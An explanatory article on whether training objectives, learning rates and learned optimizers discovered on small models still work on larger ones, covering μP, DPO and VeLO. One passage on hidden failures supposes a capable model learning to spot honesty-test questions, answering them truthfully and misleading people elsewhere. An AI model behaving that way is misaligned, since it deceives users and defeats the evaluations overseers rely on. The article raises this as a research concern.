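# Do Training Objectives Discovered on Small Models Stay Safe at Scale?

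## How a training objective is discovered, and what changes when the model grows

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to lower a score called the loss. For most of the field's history, people decided by hand how big each adjustment should be, what the loss should measure and which data the network should see. Researchers now leave a growing share of these decisions to automated search. Lately, a language model often does the searching by writing candidate training procedures as code, testing them and trying again.

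Such a search can take dozens to many thousands of trial runs, so researchers usually do it on small models, where each run takes less compute, and then use the winner in a larger model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a typical case. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, left an AI agent to experiment on a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. The same 20 changes then cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to work this way, with agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales".

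It is easy to check at each larger model size whether a procedure still speeds up training, but much less obvious how to check whether a procedure meant to make a model honest still works.

### Two nested loops

An automated search has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is an ordinary training run, or inner training: a model's weights change under some fixed procedure until the run ends. The outer loop, called meta-training or simply the search, scores the finished model, changes the procedure, and starts another inner run. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, write the goal of the outer loop as

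max over γ of E[ η(π_K) ], with π_K the model after K steps of training on f^γ.

Here γ is the set of meta-parameters, everything the search can change, and f^γ is the objective they define. The function η is the meta-objective, the score the search uses to rank procedures, such as a final loss or a benchmark result. E is an average over runs, because two runs of the same procedure rarely give exactly the same result.

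In most work on optimizers, the average also runs over tasks. For each trial, *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) draws a dataset, a loss and a set of starting weights from a fixed collection. That collection, including its model sizes and run lengths, is the meta-training distribution. It can be very narrow. For example, the optimizers in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) were meta-trained on four tiny image-classification tasks.

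The average covers only the meta-training distribution. If a procedure would ruin a model a hundred times larger, that does not lower its score, because the search never trained such a model. How well a procedure works outside its meta-training distribution is called its meta-generalization, and the formula above does not guarantee it. A procedure can overfit to its small tasks much as a model can overfit to its training data.

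The meta-objective matters just as much. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) scored candidate optimizers on the training loss at the last step, whereas most earlier work had used the average loss over the run. This produced lower final losses, but the loss sometimes stalled or even rose in the middle of a run, because the score didn't penalize that.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had agents search for better reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models. They used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters (weights) so that they could iterate quickly. They evaluated 64 algorithms, including the standard one they started from, and the winner raised a weighted average of six mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. Other variants beat it on at least four of the six, so a different weighting could have produced a different winner.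 The same average both guided the search and measured its result, and the best of 64 noisy scores tends to overstate how good that algorithm is. Some of a discovered algorithm's advantage can therefore disappear on a second test, even on a model of the same size.

### What the search is allowed to change

The simplest search is for a single number. Plain gradient descent updates the weights by subtracting α times the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate α is the only meta-parameter, so the search consists of trying several values.

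Metz and colleagues replaced that multiplication with a learned optimizer, a small neural network that takes in gradients and other statistics of the training run and outputs the weight updates. Its meta-parameters are the small network's own weights, and finding good ones took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Learned optimizers of this type apply the same computation to every weight, so they can run on a network of any size, but they won't necessarily run well.

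A search can also change the loss function, which alters what training aims at as well as how it gets there. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, distinguish what is learned, such as an optimizer or a loss, from the method used to find it. These methods differ enormously in how many evaluations they need. The search that found Lion, a well-known optimizer, evolved formulas by random mutation and used 30,000 evaluations in a single run. Searches in which a language model proposes the candidates typically evaluate only tens of them. This makes it feasible to search for losses for language models, where every trial requires fine-tuning a model.

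The broadest searches may change the whole training recipe, including the data. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had worked on alignment problems one at a time, reading the literature, proposing methods and datasets, training other models on them and testing the results. One winning recipe consisted of just over 2,000 training examples, which Claude had built from simple templates or public datasets.

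The more freedom a search has, the less theory there is for adapting its result to a larger model. Mathematics offers some guidance on how the best learning rate should change as a network widens, but there is no comparable formula for how a set of 2,000 examples should change when the model trained on them is ten times larger.

### What "larger" means

Scaling a method can mean increasing any of at least five things. Width is the number of units in each layer, and depth is the number of layers. The training horizon is the length of the run in steps or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Batch size is the amount of data used for each weight update; multiplied by the number of steps, it gives the total data size. Capability is what the finished model can do.

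A method can transfer across one kind of growth and fail across another. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used μP, a set of rules for rescaling initial weights and learning rates with width. The best learning rate stayed the same as they made a model eight times wider, but decreased as they trained on more tokens. A claim that a learning rate transfers to larger models therefore needs to specify which kind of growth it covers.

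Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, estimate that the best learning rate falls by a factor of about √κ when a model trains for κ times as many steps, so a run sixteen times longer needs about a quarter of the rate. A batch κ times larger instead needs a rate √κ times higher.

Learned optimizers also have separate problems with model size and run length. Metz and colleagues found that theirs fell behind ordinary optimizers on models beyond roughly 500 million parameters. It also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, including on a graph network with only three layers. A later learned optimizer, *Celo2* (2026), was tested on both at once, with a run 25 times longer than any in its meta-training and a task 30,000 times larger.

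Capability does not depend on size alone, since a newer model can outperform an older one with more parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single numerical scale by combining their results on different benchmarks, without assuming how capability grows with training compute. Capability makes little difference to how an optimizer works, because the arithmetic of a weight update is the same however capable the model is. For an alignment objective, capability may matter more than any other aspect of growth, because a more capable model may find ways of scoring well that a small model could not.

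### Preference pairs, reward models and the DPO loss

Alignment training for language models often starts from preference pairs. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The usual way to turn such marks into mathematics is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden reward r and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the difference in reward:

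P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))).

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a network that learns to predict r from many such pairs. It is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

The classical method then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high predicted reward, minus a penalty:

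average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model).

The reference model is the language model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the log of how many times likelier each answer has become, and it is zero when nothing has changed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

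Rafailov and colleagues then showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best possible solution to the penalized problem has a known form, in which each answer's probability equals its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant for that prompt. Turn this around and the reward becomes β times the log-ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the language model and its reference copy:

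DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−βρ)),

ρ = log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

ρ measures how much more the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen during training than that of the rejected one. Suppose β = 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so ρ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 6 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 4, then ρ = 10 and the loss drops to 0.313. If instead the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 6 and the rejected answer's rises by 4, then ρ = −10 and the loss is 1.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to ρ is larger for pairs that the model has in the wrong order, and is about 2.7 times as large at ρ = −10 as at ρ = 10.

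If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 15, ρ is again 10 and the loss is again 0.313, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Yet the model has become less likely to write the answer that people preferred.

The loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)) follows from the Bradley-Terry assumption, but other functions of βρ can also train a model. Lu and colleagues had a language model propose such functions, which led them to a loss called DiscoPOP.

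### How a discovered objective can go wrong on a larger model

The easiest outcome to detect is a failure that shows up in ordinary training measurements. When Metz and colleagues first applied their learned optimizer to a language model of 100 million parameters, many runs diverged. They found that activations, the signals passing between layers, were growing without limit, and fixed this by adding a small pull on the weights towards zero. The fault used up time and computing power, but they could not have missed it.

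Loss of benefit is harder to see, because the procedure runs normally at the new scale but no longer beats the baseline. For example, in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a training method that agents discovered on small open models brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The benefit can also shrink without disappearing. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for each part of a small network, and the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. At about 600 times the compute, that ratio fell to 1.32.

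Researchers can only detect that an objective has lost its benefit at large scale by doing a comparison run at that scale, which a small-scale search is meant to avoid. Kim and colleagues trained a 155-billion-parameter model at the learning rate their small runs had predicted, and the training loss fell smoothly. They acknowledge that confirming this rate was the best would require sweeps at full size, which were not feasible.

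A hidden failure is worse than either, because the measured score looks good while the behavior it is meant to measure deteriorates. Suppose a search finds a recipe that raises a small model's score on an honesty test. A more capable model trained with the same recipe might learn to recognize the kind of question such tests contain, answer those truthfully, and mislead people elsewhere. Its score would still go up, perhaps by more than the small model's did.

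Optimizers are fairly well protected against this because their job is to lower the training loss, which can be measured directly. Alignment can't be. People want a model that behaves well in situations nobody has written down, but they can only measure a proxy, such as a reward model's output, a benchmark score, or behavior in a simulated conversation. Anthropic concedes this about its own August experiments, which included tests with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long adversarial conversations. It writes that such evaluations "are only proxies for real-world misalignment". A search on small models selects whatever raises the proxy on those models. A rising score can't show whether the proxy will still track the behavior people want in a larger or more capable model.

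## Learning rates tuned on small models and reused on large ones

Researchers call it hyperparameter transfer when they tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Learning rates have more theory behind them than any other kind of discovered procedure, but copying one unchanged to a larger model still usually fails.

### Why the best rate drifts with width

Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whether the raw gradient is large or small. Each unit in a hidden layer of width n outputs a weighted sum of n inputs. If the inputs have a size of about 1 and all the weight changes push the sum in the same direction, one step changes the unit's output by about η × n.

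With η = 0.001, that change is 0.256 at width 256. At width 8,192, the same learning rate produces a change of 8.19, far larger than the signal's normal size of about 1. Making η proportional to 1/n fixes this. The larger model is 32 times as wide, so its learning rate is 32 times smaller, about 0.00003, and the change per step is again 0.256.

This calculation assumes that the weight changes line up perfectly with the inputs. If the signs of their products were random, the products would mostly cancel, and the total would grow only with the square root of the width, from 0.016 at width 256 to 0.09 at width 8,192. The right correction would then be to divide the learning rate by about 5.7 instead of 32. Much of the later research depends on how well updates line up with inputs in real training.

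*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which popularized hyperparameter transfer, demonstrates the drift with small image classifiers trained by plain gradient descent at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the narrowest network's best rate either gave very bad results on the widest network or made training diverge. The best rate also drifted for transformers, the networks behind language models, trained with Adam.

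### The μP rules

Lowering the rate for the whole network would not be enough, because not every layer sums over the width. The embedding layer is a table that turns each token into a list of n numbers, and the network simply looks the numbers up. If the embedding rate fell as 1/n, a very wide model would hardly train its embeddings at all. μP, the maximal update parametrization, therefore has separate rules for each type of layer:

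| Weights | Sums over the width? | Variance of initial weights | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (input) | No | Same at every width | Same at every width |
| Hidden | Yes | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output | Yes | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n |

The small initial output weights guard against a second kind of alignment. If random output weights have variance 1/n and are unrelated to the activations they multiply, the sum stays about the same size as n grows. If training aligns the activations with those weights, the sum grows with √n. Starting with variance 1/n² prevents this growth. μP also changes attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers. Transformers usually divide the result by √d, which suits unrelated lists. The lists become correlated during training, so μP divides by d instead.

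All of these rules have the same goal. *Extending μP* (Gupta, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) states it as two conditions: the typical size of a layer's activations and the typical size of their change in one step should both be independent of width. The rules that meet these conditions depend on the optimizer. LAMB, for example, already rescales each layer's update to match the size of its weights, so its learning rates need no width correction. Muon, which evens out the strength of an update across its directions, needs none for hidden layers either. This matters because most of the evidence on μP still comes from AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, which Muon has been displacing since 2025, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026).

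### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, tried random settings on this small model and copied the best ones to the full model. The search used 7% as much compute as the full training run. The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model of twice the size.

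The researchers disclose two flaws in that comparison. The rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and it used 16-bit arithmetic, whereas the μP model needed 32-bit arithmetic to avoid diverging. Some of the gain may come from these differences instead of better settings. The μP model also did not score higher on every test. Accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 66.7% to 72.0% on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense sentence completion, but accuracy with several examples fell from 77.1% to 74.7% on LAMBADA, which tests word prediction.

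The result was cleaner for BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy, training each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Together these runs used about as much compute as training the 350-million-parameter BERT-large once. The transferred settings lowered BERT-large's test loss from 1.731 to 1.683. When the researchers copied settings from the proxy without the μP rules, training diverged.

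A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation compared tuning the full model directly with tuning a model a quarter as wide and transferring the settings. With the same compute, the team could try 5 settings on the full model or 64 on the narrower one. They repeated each search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. Unlucky searches did much worse on the full model, where the 25th percentile was 33.62, compared with 35.27 for transfer.

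### The rules work, but not entirely for the stated reason

The derivation of μP describes the first steps of training in a very wide network. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured what happens afterwards. They split the relative change in a layer's output into two factors:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights.

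The alignment ratio measures how well a weight update lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to how well the existing weights do. μP assumes that this ratio grows with the square root of the network's width, so it makes the relative weight changes smaller in wider networks. In Kosson and colleagues' runs with LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, the ratio started out as μP assumes but quickly fell to about 1 at every width tested. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed the same relative weight changes, so μP's correction was wrong.

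Their explanation is that the theory assumes a network's width is much larger than the number of tokens in a batch. A token's own contribution to an update aligns perfectly with its input, while other tokens' contributions align only by chance. In a very wide network, the token's own contribution dominates. Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens on layers with at most 6,144 inputs. In their simplified model of uncorrelated gradients, the chance contributions would then add up to about 13 times a token's own. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens are similar, which keeps alignment high, but this similarity fades.

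Learning rates still transfer because of weight decay, a small pull towards zero that multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay strength. After a while, the growth from updates balances the shrinkage, and the relative size of each update settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). Suppose a network becomes 16 times wider and μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, relative updates end up four times smaller, as μP prescribes. Under independent weight decay, λ rises sixteenfold, so ηλ and the relative updates don't change. Practitioners had already noticed that μP works better with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues show that this is because it eventually cancels the reduction in relative updates that μP prescribes.

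They argue that μP is mostly useful as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. They tested this by replacing the μP scaling with an exponential warmup. Learning rates then transferred well, although the schedule could need tuning and training was somewhat less stable at high rates. Longer versions of the usual linear warmup did not work as well.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reached a different answer. They tested all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and the standard setup (the embedding rate, the initial output weights, the rate for the normalization layers and the attention scaling) on language models of up to about a billion parameters. Changing only the embedding rate was enough to make the standard setup match μP on all three measures of transfer. Giving μP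 the slow embedding rate brought back the standard setup's instability. Timing also mattered, since slowing the embedding layer early in a μP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

The two findings conflict less than they seem, because the baselines differ. Kalra and Barkeshli's standard setup already scales the hidden layers' learning rate by 1/n and holds ηλ constant, so they tested what else μP contributes and found it was mostly a higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Kosson and colleagues tested whether the hidden layers need the 1/n rule at all, and found that they need it mainly at the start of training. The two groups still disagree somewhat about weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without weight decay in their most stable setups, and found that adding it could not fix the unstable ones. They ran each configuration only once, on a single dataset,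 so small differences between their setups may be noise.

Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, tried to correct the rule itself for a transformer that keeps its activations and weights at a fixed length. They too saw strong alignment early on and weak alignment later, so they chose a rule halfway between the two extremes, with hidden-layer rates proportional to n to the power −3/4. A network 32 times wider then gets a rate about 13 times lower, instead of 32 times lower under μP. On models from 0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters, the best rate barely moved, whereas under μP it drifted slightly upwards. They describe this as a correction to μP's theory rather than a refutation of μP, which still transferred decently. Their measurements also showed no sign of the alignment that μP's small initial output weights guard against, which fits Kalra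 and Barkeshli's finding that those initial weights hardly mattered.

### Longer runs need lower rates

None of the width rules accounts for the length of training. Kim and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell on longer runs. The fall was nearly the same in models of 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, so it does not depend on width.

Researchers disagree about how much to lower the learning rate for longer runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues included their square-root rule for run length in Complete(d)P, a set of scaling rules that also covers width, depth and batch size. They treat training as steady movement plus random jitter from the choice of batches, and argue that a longer run should take smaller steps so that it follows the same path with less jitter. Shigida and colleagues tested the exponent on their own models, found that one half was too large, and settled on one third,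 which gives a cube-root rule. For a run 100 times longer, the square-root rule cuts the rate to 10% of its original value and the cube-root rule cuts it to about 22%.

Independent evidence favors the cube root, at least for some models. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training a 208-million-parameter model on between 10.4 and 166.4 billion tokens. The best learning rate fell from about 0.015 to about 0.006 as the number of tokens grew, an exponent of 0.32. Predicting the best rate for each run length from the others gave an average error of 1.5%. The paper notes that Bjorck and colleagues had earlier found the same exponent for AdamW on different architectures and data, and speculates that it may be universal.

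That seems premature. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that Bjorck and colleagues' exponents ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on model size, which leaves room for both rules. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) derives the shift in a simple mathematical model, where its size depends on the task and the model. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) still applies the 0.32 exponent to several optimizers without retuning at each run length, but acknowledges that nobody has established this as the best rule for that setting.

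The best learning-rate schedule can also change with the length of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules, in which the rate either held steady or dropped at fixed intervals, over five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. Dropping the rate early helps in a short run because a low final rate reduces the loss straight away, but a long run makes more progress if the rate stays high. A search that scores only short runs will therefore pick a schedule that drops the rate too soon for a long one.

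The rules are even less reliable when data is repeated. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models for many passes over the same small datasets. The published rules for weight decay contradict one another in this setting, and none accounts for the number of passes. The team instead fitted formulas to the best settings they found in small runs. These formulas predicted good settings for a run with 16 times the compute and did better than every published rule the team tried.

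### Depth gives inconsistent results

A deep transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. The depth rules multiply each block's output by L to the power −α, where L is the number of blocks and α is between 1/2 and 1, to stop the total from growing with L. Dey and colleagues, who developed the CompleteP rules that Complete(d)P extends, found that learning rates transferred across depth at α = 1 but not at 1/2. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that they transferred at both values, and that 1/2 gave a slightly lower loss on their largest model. They first suspected that the results differed because of an extra normalization step in their own attention layers, but learning rates still transferred when they removed it. They also noticed that Dey and colleagues' published code doesn't use the recommended setting for ε, a small constant in Adam that prevents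 division by zero. It is unknown whether this explains the disagreement.

Shigida and colleagues found that the learning rate for their normalized transformer transferred reasonably well from 8 to 128 blocks without any depth rule. When they added the theoretical learning-rate correction for α = 1/2, transfer broke down. In *Tensor Programs V*, learning rates transferred across depth only when normalization came before each block rather than after it, and even then the best scale for the initial weights didn't transfer.

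### Fast transfer

Even a rule that is correct for infinitely wide networks can be useless if the best learning rate approaches its limit too slowly as width grows. *Tensor Programs V* raised this as a puzzle. The small model must be large enough that its best learning rate has stopped changing with size, but its performance must still be improving with size, or there would be no reason to train the large one.

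Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, made the condition exact. They define three gaps for a model of width n, each relative to an infinitely wide model:

- a is the difference in loss when both models use their own best settings.
- b is the distance between those two best settings.
- c is the loss the infinitely wide model gives up by using the small model's best setting.

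A loss curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point, so c is proportional to b². Transfer is fast if c shrinks faster than a as the width grows. Suppose doubling the width halves a. If it also halves b, then c falls to a quarter, and the extra loss from not retuning soon becomes negligible. If doubling the width only divides b by √2, then c halves along with a. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in this case, tuning on a small model makes no better use of compute in the long run than tuning the larger model directly.

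μP does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which a two-layer network trained under μP learns an artificial task. The best learning rate jumped abruptly at width 8,192, and the rate that had been best up to then was clearly wrong for wider networks. A team that tested a few widths below the jump would have seen no warning.

They conjecture that language models usually avoid this because most of the reduction in loss comes from a few directions of weight change that are similar at every width, and these directions determine the best learning rate. They think the remaining directions explain why wider models do better but hardly affect the best rate. Experiments with Adam support the idea. With Muon, the reduction in loss was spread over many more directions, so there is less reason to expect the best learning rate to stay stable as width grows.

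Proofs of learning rate transfer cover only much simpler cases. In *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) proved that transfer is fast in a linear network with one trainable layer, as long as the number of steps grows more slowly than the square root of the width. Training in practice is far from meeting this condition. Kalra and Barkeshli note that when data grows in proportion to model size, the number of steps grows with the square of the width. Sakai and Imaizumi also constructed a case in which the best learning rate settles at the usual speed but transfer isn't fast, because the performance gap closes as quickly as the penalty. Evidence that the best learning rate settles is therefore not enough to show that transfer is useful.

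### Knowing what to hold constant

Learning rates transfer well across width because researchers identified a quantity that should stay constant, the change in a layer's output per step, and can measure it with little compute. In a coordinate check, they train networks of several widths for a few steps and see whether the activations change by similar amounts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that a small error in CompleteP's rule for ε in the embedding layer made their networks fail this check, so they could correct the error without a large training run.

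The check covers only the first few steps, so it can miss problems that appear later. In Kosson and colleagues' experiments, μP with ordinary weight decay behaved correctly at the start but transferred poorly over longer runs. The goal of keeping output changes constant was right, but the μP rule achieved it later in training only with a weight-decay setting that contradicted the theory.

Researchers have since extended the μP rules to learned optimizers, in a method called μLO. *Tensor Programs V* warns that the rules may not be sufficient for fine-tuning on small datasets. Such fine-tuning risks overfitting, and the right regularization depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Much alignment training is fine-tuning of this kind, including the recipe that Anthropic's Claude models put together, which uses about 2,000 examples.

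## Learned optimizers on models larger than any they were trained on

μP rescales a learning rate, a single number whose effect people understand. A learned optimizer can have thousands of meta-parameters, and nobody can read off from them how its updates will behave on a wider layer or in a longer run. Researchers have mostly had to try the optimizer on bigger models and see what happens.

Metz and colleagues trace learned optimizers to 1992, when Samy Bengio and others searched for update rules for very simple networks. Interest revived in 2016, when Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network to act as an optimizer, and it reached lower losses than Adam on small problems. STAR, a 2022 design, added hand-written parts such as an ordinary descent term and weight decay to keep training stable. VeLO, which Google researchers released later that year, was meta-trained on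 many kinds of tasks in the hope that it would work on new ones.

### How VeLO works

VeLO has two levels. At the upper level, each weight tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's matrix) gets its own copy of an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The LSTM's inputs are summaries: the mean and variance of the weights, running averages of the gradients and their squares, whether the training loss is falling or rising, and how much of the run remains.

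The lower level is a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. It runs separately for every weight in the model and outputs a direction and a magnitude for that weight's update. The LSTM sets the tiny network's own weights by blending a bank of tiny networks that are also learned during meta-training. The LSTM also sets an overall step size for its tensor.

VeLO does most of its computation per tensor, which reduces the total because a model has far fewer tensors than weights. Metz and colleagues still measured about 46 times as much computation per weight as plain gradient descent. On very large models, however, the optimizer accounts for a small part of the computation in each step, and they estimated that VeLO would add only about 2% to the computation needed to train a model with 540 billion parameters.

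Finding good meta-parameters is the hard part. The final weights of a training run depend so sensitively on the optimizer that differentiating through thousands of steps gives unstable results. The team used evolution strategies instead. They added a small random change ε to all the meta-parameters and trained a model to the end, then subtracted the same ε and trained again from the same starting weights on the same data. Comparing the two final losses gives an estimate of the gradient:

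estimated gradient = average of ε × [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] / (2σ²).

θ stands for the meta-parameters, L for the training loss at the end of the run, and σ for the typical size of the random changes. If adding ε gives a lower loss than subtracting it, θ moves in the direction of ε. Each comparison takes two complete training runs, which helps explain why VeLO used 4,000 TPU-months.

The tasks came from a random generator. It picked a type of model (image classifiers, autoencoders, small transformers, even other learned optimizers), then a dataset, width, depth and activation function. It also distorted some tasks, for example by rescaling the weights, delaying the gradients or lowering the numerical precision. Because some tasks took over a thousand times longer than others, the generator favored fast ones, which were mostly small.

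Meta-training ran for about four weeks in four phases, and the team changed the training distribution by hand when something went wrong. The first phase used the smallest problems and lasted 17 days. When tests showed signs of overfitting to these problems, the team moved to mid-sized ones. Some test runs then diverged, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the batch size. Finally, after seeing poor results on long runs, they raised the maximum length from 20,000 to 200,000 steps. They call the process "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated", and they had the resources to do it only once.

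### Where VeLO won

The main test was a set of 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. VeLO beat Adam on all of them without any tuning, even though Adam's learning rate was tuned for each task. On about half the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam.

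These 83 tasks resembled the ones in meta-training. A harder test used six workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, all much larger than the meta-training tasks. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of them. When Adam got 100 tuning runs instead of 20, it beat VeLO on one of those five, a translation workload.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads and found it much less impressive. Compared with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, it reached the lowest training loss on only one workload, a graph network that predicts molecular properties. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, its training loss was more than twice Adam's.

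Rezk and colleagues also disputed that VeLO has no settings to tune, because the user has to enter the planned number of steps. When they entered 75% of the available budget, VeLO reached the target training loss in time on an advertising dataset but not on the molecule task. When they entered 100%, it reached the target in time on the molecule task but not on the advertising dataset.

The molecule task was the one MLCommons workload on which Metz and colleagues had found VeLO clearly behind, at about the middle of their tuned Adam runs. The other team did not tune Adam, which may explain the reversal. Whether a learned optimizer "wins" depends a good deal on how much its competitors are tuned.

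### Where VeLO lost

VeLO's advantage over hand-designed optimizers shrank as models grew, though the rate varied between experiments. In tests at many widths, it kept a roughly constant lead over tuned Adam on transformers, but Adam caught up or overtook it on the widest autoencoders and image classifiers. Among large vision transformers, VeLO matched or beat a heavily tuned Adam on the smaller models and fell behind at about 300 million and 650 million parameters. The meta-training distribution contained only a few tasks even 5% as large as a 500-million-parameter model.

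The largest test was a single training run of an 8-billion-parameter language model on 160 billion tokens. Training was unstable, even with the weight decay that had made training work for the 100-million-parameter language model. VeLO also made less progress per step than Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even though the team had not tuned Adafactor and gave VeLO batches four times as large.

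VeLO failed more abruptly as run length increased. On a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals, it reached a lower loss in 46,000 steps than the hand-tuned baseline reached in 184,000. With 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs. The fourth phase of meta-training had included runs that long, so the failure began at the edge of the meta-training distribution.

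VeLO also performed poorly on models that were already partly trained, whereas every meta-training run had started from random weights. When the team trained a small image classifier with Adam and then switched to VeLO, the loss immediately spiked. It later recovered and ended up lower than if Adam had continued, but higher than if VeLO had been used from the beginning. Alignment training normally starts from an existing model, so this gap in VeLO's meta-training would matter there.

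VeLO's training tasks also didn't include reinforcement learning. The team tried VeLO on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving to the right. With one standard training algorithm, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam, and with another it learned only to stand still.

### Building the width rule into the optimizer

Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, asked whether μP could stop learned optimizers from failing on wide networks. They worked out the rules for two designs, VeLO's and a simpler one that consists of just the small per-weight network. In both, the change to a weight w in a hidden layer becomes

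change in w = −(1/n) × α × 0.001 × d × exp(0.001 × m),

where n is the number of inputs to the layer, d and m are the direction and magnitude that the small network outputs, and α is the tensor's step size (always 1 in the simpler design). The factor 1/n sits outside the learned part, so meta-training doesn't have to discover it. The output layer also needs changes to its starting weights and a fixed multiplier.

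They prove that these rules satisfy the conditions of μP if weights and inputs become aligned during training. Kosson and colleagues found that this alignment fades after the early part of a run, so the proof may not describe most of training, although the experiments still worked.

The team meta-trained both designs with and without the μP rules, using the same tasks and compute. The tasks were all image classification with plain three-layer networks 128, 512 or 1,024 units wide, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. They then used the learned optimizers to train much wider networks, including transformers for language and vision, for 5,000 steps. Without μP, the simpler design diverged on the original image task at widths above 2,048. With μP, the loss kept improving as width increased to 8,192, the widest they tried.

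This table gives the average rank of each optimizer by training loss on the widest version of five tasks, where 1 would mean that it won every time:

| Optimizer | μP rules | Average rank after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learned optimizer | Yes | 1.6 |
| VeLO design | Yes | 2.0 |
| Adam | Yes | 2.6 |
| AdamW | No | 3.8 |
| Simple learned optimizer | No | 5.2 |
| VeLO design | No | 5.8 |

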